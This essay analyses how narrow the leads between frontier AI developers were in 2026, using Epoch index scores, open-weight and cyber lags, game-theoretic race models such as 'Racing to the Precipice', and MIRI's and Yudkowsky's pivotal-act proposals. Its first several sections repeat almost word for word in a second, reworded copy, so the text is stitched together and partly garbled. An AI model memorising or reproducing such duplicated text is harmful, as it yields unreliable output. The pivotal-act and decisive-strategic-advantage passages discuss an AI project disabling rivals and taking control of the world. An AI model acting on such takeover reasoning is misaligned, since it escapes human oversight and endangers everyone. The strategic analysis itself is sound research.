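# Narrow leads between AI developers and the safety plans that depend on one of them being ahead

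## What a lead is and how narrow leads were in 2026

Many plans for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that one careful developer will be ahead of all the others. That developer can use the extra time to make its own systems safe or to keep less careful developers from building dangerous ones.

Most of these plans address the danger of misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this in systems more capable than people, and a company in close competition may not have time to find one. Frontier developers are companies whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. In 2026 the main ones were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba,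 were some months behind.

A lead is the time, in calendar months, that the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. It is narrow if it is shorter than the time a given safety plan needs. A three-month lead may be plenty for a plan that needs a few weeks of extra testing, but far too short for one that needs years of research.

The length of a lead also depends on which rival it is measured against. A company that wants to slow down without losing first place needs to know its lead over its nearest rival. A company that fears what a reckless competitor would do with the same technology needs to know its lead over the least careful rival, which can be a good deal longer. For example, two careful companies might be level with each other and both half a year ahead of a third that skips safety work. A capability index can't measure this second kind of lead without a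 ranking of developers by how careful they are, and the developers would be unlikely to agree on one. A company's lead over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is the time until its capabilities are available in that form. After that, no company can withdraw them or watch how people use them. Governments mostly talk about one country's lead over another, in practice the United States over China.

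### Turning test scores into months

A lead is the time a rival will take to catch up, so nobody can observe it while it lasts. Analysts can measure past leads by how long rivals took to match an earlier leader. If a second company releases an equally good model three months after the first, the first had a lead of three months. It is hard to judge whether two models are equally good, and most analysts use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

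Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a curve to each benchmark, on which a model of capability $C$ should score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ its slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, gets 150. A score means nothing alone; only the differences do.

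The leading model on this index changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median one led for about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

Those seven weeks are how long a model stays on top, not how long a company does, and the model that displaces it often comes from the same company. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, one OpenAI model replaced another in 8 of the 17 changes at the top. OpenAI held the top for six months with four successive models, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June 2026.

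That was not a six-month lead either, because OpenAI kept releasing new models. The lead is better measured by how long rivals took to match each one. GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, and no other company's released model scored as high until Claude Fable 5, 96 days later. For GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, the wait was 47 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, the December model, after 56 days, but no rival passed it until day 126. Going by released models, OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival in this period was somewhere between six weeks and four months.

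The same scores, which Epoch AI took on 1 September 2026, can also be used to compare companies. The last column converts points into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch found the index's top score has risen since September 2024.

| Developer | Best model on the index | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
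| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Within days newer models had lifted the two highest scores to about 165 and 167, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in front. Two points at 14 points a year is one seventh of a year, or roughly 1.7 months. (MindStudio, a software vendor, gives the record that Astra broke as 163. That would make the gap four points and the lead about 3.4 months.)

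The 1.7-month lead may be within measurement error. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for the top models extend about three points either way, which is equivalent to two and a half months. If the errors on the two scores were independent, the difference between the scores would range from roughly minus two to plus six points, so the supposed leader could be anywhere from two months behind to five months ahead. The errors are probably not independent, since the models face many of the same tests, so the real range should be somewhat narrower, but I would still expect it to include zero.

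## What a lead is and how narrow leads were in 2026

Many plans for avoiding a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume that one careful developer will be ahead of all the others. That developer can then use the extra time either to make its own systems safe or to keep less careful developers from building dangerous ones.

Most of these plans address the danger of misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this in systems more capable than people, and looking for one takes time that a company in close competition may not have. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. The main ones in 2026 were OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). xAI, Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek,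 Moonshot and Alibaba, were some months behind.

A lead is the number of calendar months the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. It is narrow if it is shorter than the time a given safety plan needs. Three months may be plenty for a plan to do a few weeks of extra testing, and far too short for one that needs years of research.

The length of a lead also depends on which rival it is measured against. A company that wants to slow down without losing first place has to measure its lead over its nearest rival. A company that fears what a reckless competitor would do with the same technology has to measure its lead over the least careful rival, which can be much longer. For example, two careful companies might be level with each other and both half a year ahead of a third that skips safety work. A capability index cannot measure this second kind of lead without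 a ranking of developers by care, and the developers would be unlikely to agree on one. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of open-weight models, so once a capability is available in that form, no company can withdraw it or watch how people use it. A company's lead over open-weight models is the time before they match its capabilities. Governments mostly talk about the lead of one country over another, in practice the United States over China.

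### Turning test scores into months

A developer's lead is the time a rival will take to match its model, so analysts can measure it only after the rival has caught up. If a second company releases an equally good model three months after the first, the first had a lead of three months. The hard part is judging whether two models are equally good, which most analysts do with benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks.

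Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits a curve to each benchmark, on which a model of capability $C$ should score

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

where $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ its slope, or how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The fit covers all models and benchmarks together. The scale is arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, gets 150. A score means nothing alone; only the differences do.

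The leading model on this index changes often. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, OpenAI's GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

Those seven weeks are how long a model stays on top, not how long one company leads another, because the model that replaces it often comes from the same company. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, one OpenAI model replaced another in 8 of the 17 changes at the top. OpenAI held the top for six months with four successive models, from 11 December 2025 until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed it on 9 June 2026.

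OpenAI kept improving its models, so that was not a six-month lead either. Its lead at a given moment is the time a rival then took to reach the same level. GPT-5.4 Pro came out on 5 March 2026, and no other company's released model scored as high until Claude Fable 5, 96 days later. For GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April, the wait was 47 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, the December model, after 56 days, but no rival passed it until day 126. Going by released models, OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival in this period was therefore somewhere between six weeks and four months.

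The table compares companies using the same data, as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI found that the top score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and the last column uses that rate to convert points into months.

| Developer | Best model on the index | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
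| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Within days newer models had lifted the two highest scores to about 165 and 167, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in front. Two points at 14 points a year is one seventh of a year, or roughly 1.7 months. (MindStudio, a software vendor, gives the record that Astra broke as 163. That would make the gap four points and the lead about 3.4 months.)

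The 1.7-month lead could be measurement error. The 90 per cent intervals for the top models extend about three points either way, and three points is equivalent to two and a half months. If the errors on the two scores were independent, the difference between them would range from roughly minus two to plus six points, so the apparent leader could be anywhere from two months behind to five months ahead. The errors are probably not independent, since the models face many of the same tests, so the real range should be somewhat narrower, but it very likely still includes zero.

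Scores also change even when the models haven't, because each new batch of results requires refitting the whole index. In the data behind an Epoch AI comparison that ran up to 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 2.7 points higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By 1 September the gap was 7.1 points. The conversion from points to months gives a lead of 2.3 months for the first gap and 6.1 months for the second.

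The size of a lead in months also depends on how fast the top of the index is rising. Among models without the step-by-step reasoning that OpenAI introduced in September 2024, it rose by only 6 points a year, so two points would have equaled four months. Companies also close gaps in jumps, when they release better models. Google's entry in the table, which is 4.6 months behind, comes from Flash, its line of small models. Google released a larger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 10 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it to take first place on a different scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The two indices are not comparable point for point, but Google seems to have closed the gap in a little over two months. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates the new flagships of Anthropic,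 Google and OpenAI to between 9 and 18 November.

### The lag of open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the old leader in at least 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score, the lag becomes six months. The average gap was 8 points, which at 14 points a year is nearly seven months.

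Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, trailed by a similar margin. It scored above GPT-5.3 Codex, the leading model until early March, so it was about four and a half months behind the frontier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far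 as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long task. AISI also warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that the newest closed models made in April 2026.

The general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag shrank. This difference may mean little because the estimates used such different methods, but both were in months rather than years.

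Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind. That estimate seems too low, because on the September scores the V4-Pro version only matched what the best American models could do before August 2025, more than eight months before DeepSeek's estimate.

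### Why rivals catch up quickly

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that knowledge about AI leaks so easily that a leader's progress helps its competitors advance too. Developers share some of it voluntarily. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, which Meta had given away, and Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

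A release can help competitors catch up even when the company keeps its methods secret. With o1, OpenAI showed competitors in September 2024 that a model improves greatly if it spends more computation on reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. On Epoch's scores, R1 beat both of the early versions of o1 that OpenAI released in September but scored three points below the full o1, which came out in December.

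Distillation is a more direct route. A developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which copies some of the rival model's abilities without repeating the work. Arbel and Tokson report that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It is unclear how much of the catching-up distillation explains. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concedes that outsiders do not know how much of Kimi K3 Moonshot copied and how much its own engineers worked out. Distillation requires access to the rival's model, so a company can prevent it by keeping the model to itself.

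Staff who change employers take what they know with them, and Arbel and Tokson list the poaching of researchers among the main channels through which knowledge reaches rivals, but they give no figures. Theft is the most abrupt channel, because anyone who copies a model's weights has that model at once, however large the developer's lead was, though not the skill to build the next one. In at least one known breach of a major AI company, the intruder took proprietary data, and Arbel and Tokson think commercial data centres are much easier targets than the facilities where states keep nuclear secrets.

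Access to chips is the main advantage that does not spread easily to competitors. The leading American companies can all get advanced chips, so none of them can count on a shortage to hold the others back. Chinese companies do face a shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in computing power at around tenfold and credits it with the seven-month lead. If a tenfold advantage really produces a lead of only seven months, the smaller differences between American companies should produce much shorter leads. Some Chinese companies may also be getting around the shortage. According to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, Moonshot almost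 certainly trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely in Thailand.

Arbel and Tokson argue against an AI race, and most of their examples are cases where the follower succeeded. GPT-4 is an example of the opposite, since it stayed ahead for a year. Arbel and Tokson do discuss stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute this to industrial capacity and to manufacturing know-how that can't be learned from a paper. AI software has less of that protection, though a small lead could become a large one during takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts.

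### Particular skills and unreleased models

An average over many benchmarks can hide a large gap in one skill. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on the general index. But when the British institute and its American counterpart tested it together, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, as The Decoder reported, and could not complete the hardest levels of a test built on real flaws in the Chrome browser. This may be partly because open-weight developers tune their models harder to public benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that such models do worse on private tests, in which case its estimate of a four-month gap is too low. The order among the top companies also varies by task. In Anthropic's own results, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 per cent on AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9. A safety plan that depends on one ability, such as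 automated AI research, needs a lead in that ability, and the general index may be a poor guide to it.

The larger gap in the evidence is that all these figures describe models the public can use. A lead measured on the models companies use internally may be longer or shorter, or a different company may hold it. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners were already using it to find and fix software flaws before any public release. Mythos had no score on the index, and OpenAI stayed at the top of the index until June. But Transformer, drawing on AISI's tests, judged that OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.5 was similar to Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, and if anything slightly worse. Someone looking only at public releases would have thought OpenAI was clearly ahead that April, when the two companies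 were about level on this skill.

Outsiders have little evidence of how large a lead is, which also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's promises to slow down. One possible gauge appeared in November 2026, when Zvi reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI had published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and had asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a company can report it without releasing the model. The figures cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, and companies could be compared only if they all tested on the same text.

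## The "Racing to the Precipice" model: safety as a function of the lead

In the short paper *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) ask how much safety a lead allows and whether rivals should know its size. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Several later models of AI races build on it.

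In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability $c$, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c-s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

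A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e=0$, a team doesn't care who wins. At $e=1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At $e=0.4$, it is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*).

Enmity is how much a team would mind losing even if the rival's AI turned out perfectly safe. It does not include fear that the rival will be careless, because the rival's low $s$ already accounts for carelessness.

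### How much safety the leader can afford

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. Let $D$ be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up, and $s$ the leader's safety. The runner-up starts $D$ behind, so it can win only if its own safety is below $s-D$. Winning is therefore worth at most about $s-D$ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. It prefers to overtake when

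$$s-D>(1-e)s,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s>\frac{D}{e}.$$

If the leader goes above $D/e$, it loses the race. If it stays below, it runs a risk it doesn't need to run. So it settles at

$$s_{\text{top}}=\min\left(1,\frac{D}{e}\right).$$

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives safety of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The runner-up has no reason to overtake at that point. It could win only with safety just under 0.1, and winning would then be worth just under 0.1 to it, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.2, or 0.1. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.25 gives safety of 0.5, and a gap of 0.5 gives full safety. With enmity of 1, full safety needs a gap of 1.

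These gaps are fractions of the speed the leader would lose by going from no precautions to total safety, so a gap of 0.1 means that it is ahead by a tenth of that loss. If the gap and the loss are both measured in time, the condition for full safety is a lead over the nearest rival of at least $e$ times the delay that total safety would cause.

Suppose total safety would delay a developer by 12 months and enmity is 0.5. The leader then needs a six-month lead for total safety. OpenAI's lead in the first half of 2026, somewhere between six weeks and four months on released models, would have allowed a safety level between 0.25 and 0.67. But if enmity were only 0.1, a lead of about five weeks would be enough for total safety. The 12-month delay and the enmity values are invented, and the results depend heavily on them.

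In the model, safety falls to zero as the lead does, so two exactly level teams take no precautions, even if they barely mind losing to each other. This is hard to believe of real companies, and it follows from the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$. When $\mu$ is high, capability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. They solve the model for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and all capabilities are public. The table gives the chance of disaster for example values, calculated from their formulas.

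| Teams | Enmity | $\mu$ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the public case, adding teams raises the danger because it narrows the lead. Only the runner-up threatens the leader, so an extra team matters only if it makes the runner-up more likely to be close behind. The average gap between the best two of $n$ teams is $\mu/(n+1)$, which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

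If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, extra teams also do harm by weakening each team's incentive to be careful. A team suffers from its own corner-cutting only if it wins, and with many competitors it probably won't.

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes a careless winner less likely if capability matters enough. Strong teams expect to win even if they are careful, so the risk comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. With enmity of 0.5 and $\mu$ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

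Public information creates a different danger, because two strong teams may discover that they are nearly level and both cut their precautions. In the paper's results, complete ignorance is never worse than private or public knowledge. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on enmity and on $\mu$, and in the last row of the table it is better. These results are more qualified than the abstract's claim that danger rises the more teams know about each other.

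Complete ignorance also seems the least realistic case for 2026. In 2013 the paper could argue that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Companies now have benchmark scores and years of training results, so they know much more about their own capability.

Lower enmity reduces risk because the runner-up has less to gain by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova and colleagues work out the effect of a windfall clause, a promise by each firm to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away a share $\tau$, and firms' enmity towards the causes that receive the money is $e_w$, the enmity that matters in the race falls to

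$$e\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_w}.$$

If the winner donates half and $e_w$ is 0.4, enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. A gap of 0.1 then gives safety of 0.32 rather than 0.2. In their design, the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up money alone. But the winner must still honour it, and they acknowledge that such a powerful firm might be able to obstruct the courts.

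### When luck helps to decide the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their model has two states, $i$ and $j$, whose scores are again capability minus safety. If the scores are $k_i$ and $k_j$, state $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

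In this formula, $e$ is the mathematical constant, not enmity. They call $m$ the decisiveness of the race. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62 per cent of the time if $m$ is 5, and 73 per cent if it is 10. As $m$ grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the leader's safety returns to $D/e$.

Luck makes a narrow lead much less dangerous, because a state that skimps on precautions may still lose. With luck included, the payoffs imply that two exactly level states choose safety of $2/(me)$, capped at 1, where $e$ is again enmity and $m$ is how strongly a small advantage affects who wins. With enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8 if $m$ is 5 and 0.4 if $m$ is 10, compared with zero in the original model.

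Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, but they expect it to be high when progress is fast and researchers know what remains to be done. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and secrecy and spending rose together. If AI follows the same course, a given lead will allow less safety as the goal gets closer.

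Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9 and $\mu$ of 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when $m$ is above about 6. Below that, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit outweighs the harm of rivals learning that they are close. Publishing the perplexity figures that OpenAI asked other companies for could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous. If the figures revealed a large gap, the laggard might give up the race, but if they revealed a tie in a decisive race, both sides would have reason to skimp on safety.

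The historical cases in the paper fit this pattern, though some fit loosely. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme and launched four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race. The United States wrongly believed that it was far behind in long-range missiles and built them quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This case shows that a false belief about a gap can drive a race, but the danger was the arsenal itself rather than careless engineering.

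### What changes when the assumptions do

In the original model, each team chooses its safety level once, without seeing what the others choose. Suppose instead that, in the example with a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could publicly bind itself to full safety before the runner-up chose. The runner-up would then win with safety of just under 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 per cent to about 10 per cent. Even the leader would be better off, because it values the rival's safer win at 0.45 and its own risky win at only 0.2.

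This would fail if there were a third team 0.1 behind the runner-up. The runner-up would have to race the third team instead, its safety would drop to 0.2, and the committed leader would have given up first place for no benefit. So in the model, a developer's binding promise can work when it has one rival but fail when it has two.

Real developers also choose more than once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race of many rounds in which teams can follow or ignore precautions each time and may lose their earnings if caught ignoring them. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's previous move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This fits the original model, in which the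 runner-up chooses less safety than the leader, but a game with volunteers is weak evidence about companies.

The model also treats the gap as fixed. In practice, a leader's releases help its rivals catch up, so its lead may be smaller at the finish than when it decides how careful to be. A wider gap isn't always safer, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If enmity is moderate, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this line of work a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high, the opposite of what $D/e$ implies.

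In the model, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If total safety reduced speed by only half as much, the same derivation would give the leader $2D/e$, so research that makes precautions less of a drag on speed does as much good as a longer lead. The assumption of a constant rate is harder to defend. The first precautions a company takes may slow it only a little and prevent a lot, in which case even a small gap would allow more safety than the formula suggests, though the last few precautions may take years.

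Finally, the model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. This fits a world in which the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but not one in which several companies train dangerous systems months apart. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own or its rival's capability, safety falls to 55 per cent of its level when only the winner's precautions count, unless the cap at full safety applies.

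Being first may also be worth less than the model assumes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A company that expects to learn from the leader's accidents has less reason to overtake it.

### More firms and less money for safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, use a different model and also find that a race with more competitors is more dangerous. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In their model, each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed because each firm tries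 to outpace the others. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. The teams in Armstrong's model never face this choice, because their worst outcome is worth zero and every success has some value to them.

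Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on risk depends on the same threshold. With few firms, they can lower the risk because each firm has more to spend on safety, while with many firms they raise it. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. They find that binding commitments can help too, because rivals slow down when one firm credibly promises to do so.

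In Armstrong's model, a merger helps most when it joins the two leading teams. On the September 2026 scores, Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.7 months and Moonshot by 4.4. With the same invented figures as before, 12 months for total safety and enmity of 0.5, a merger of Anthropic and OpenAI would have raised the leader's safety from 0.12 to 0.73.

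## Pivotal acts: one project acting before others catch up

If a company builds a powerful AI safely but a competitor builds a dangerous one three months later, the first company's care has only delayed the disaster by three months.

The most drastic proposal is a pivotal act, a single action that advanced AI makes possible and that permanently prevents others from building AI that destroys the world. The plan requires a lead because one project would have to carry out the act before anyone else caught up.

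### What the original texts assume about rivals

The idea builds on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough of an edge, in technology and otherwise, to take over the world completely. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he asks whether the leading AI project would get one, and thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. If a project reached strong superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) months before its nearest rival, it could use that time to stop all the others and form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Bostrom expects progress to become exponential once AI does most of the work of improving itself, so he thinks the leader could well gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

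A project with such an advantage does not have to use it. A pivotal act would use it only in a limited way, because preventing dangerous AI does not require running the world, but rivals might see little difference between the two.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out a plan along these lines in its fundraising appeal for 2017. MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-term future, humanity would need a long, stable period to work out what it wants, which it can't have while any of several projects might cause a catastrophe. So somebody first has to end this "acute risk period", probably with a technology that AGI helps to develop. MIRI wanted the AGI to have only the capabilities this job requires, because it expected every extra capability to make the system harder to align. Some readers took this as advice to do the minimum of safety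 work. MIRI replied in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that it meant the opposite, and that it was not trying to build AGI itself.

MIRI said such a project would need a lead large enough to spend "a substantial amount of time on safety measures", but did not say how many months or years that meant. The project would also need tight secrecy, trustworthy leadership and a commitment to the common good, and MIRI believed that no existing project had all of these. MIRI expected most kinds of AGI to take years to align after the fact, unless developers chose a design that they understood from the start. A project that left alignment until the end would therefore need a lead of several years.

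In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. Elsewhere in the essay, a rival catches up in six months. He reasons that weaker and weaker actors can build AGI because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He concludes that whoever has AGI while few others do must use it for something large enough to stop the rest. His usual example is destroying the world's AI chips. He does not recommend this, and chose it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

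Yudkowsky also denies that a weak, harmless AI could perform a pivotal act. If an act that easy existed, people could probably do it today without AI. A project can't practise the act either. AI systems normally learn a task through huge numbers of attempts, but the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt to disable its chips.

Rivals now seem to be catching up faster than his estimate of five within two years. In the September 2026 benchmark scores, seven companies were within about six months of the leader. Benchmark scores are a poor measure of who could destroy the world, and the followers might take longer to make the last advances needed for that. But the scores don't suggest that any company was two years ahead of its nearest rivals.

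### The timing condition

The clock starts when the leader's system becomes powerful enough for the act. The leader then needs some time, $T_{\text{safe}}$, to make the system safe enough to use, and some time, $T_{\text{act}}$, to carry out the act. If its lead is $L$, the plan can work only if

$$T_{\text{safe}}+T_{\text{act}}<L.$$

The lead that matters here is the one over the nearest careless rival, provided that the leader can tell which rivals are careful.

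Suppose, for illustration, that making the system safe takes 12 months and the act takes one, so the leader needs a lead of more than 13 months. A two-year lead leaves 11 months to spare, but a two-month lead leaves only one month for safety work that needs 12. In that case, the leader can use a barely tested system, or it can keep working and let its rivals catch up.

The condition may be too generous, because a rival only needs an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and the act may need a more powerful one. The leader would then have to use part of its lead to make its system more capable, which would probably also make the system harder to align.

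Yudkowsky's standard for "safe enough" is low. He would accept a system that carried out the act and had less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. Even so, he thinks humanity is nowhere near meeting that standard. He guesses that researchers could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. On released models, OpenAI led its nearest rival by at most about four months in the first half of 2026, which would be too short even with the textbook if his guess is right.

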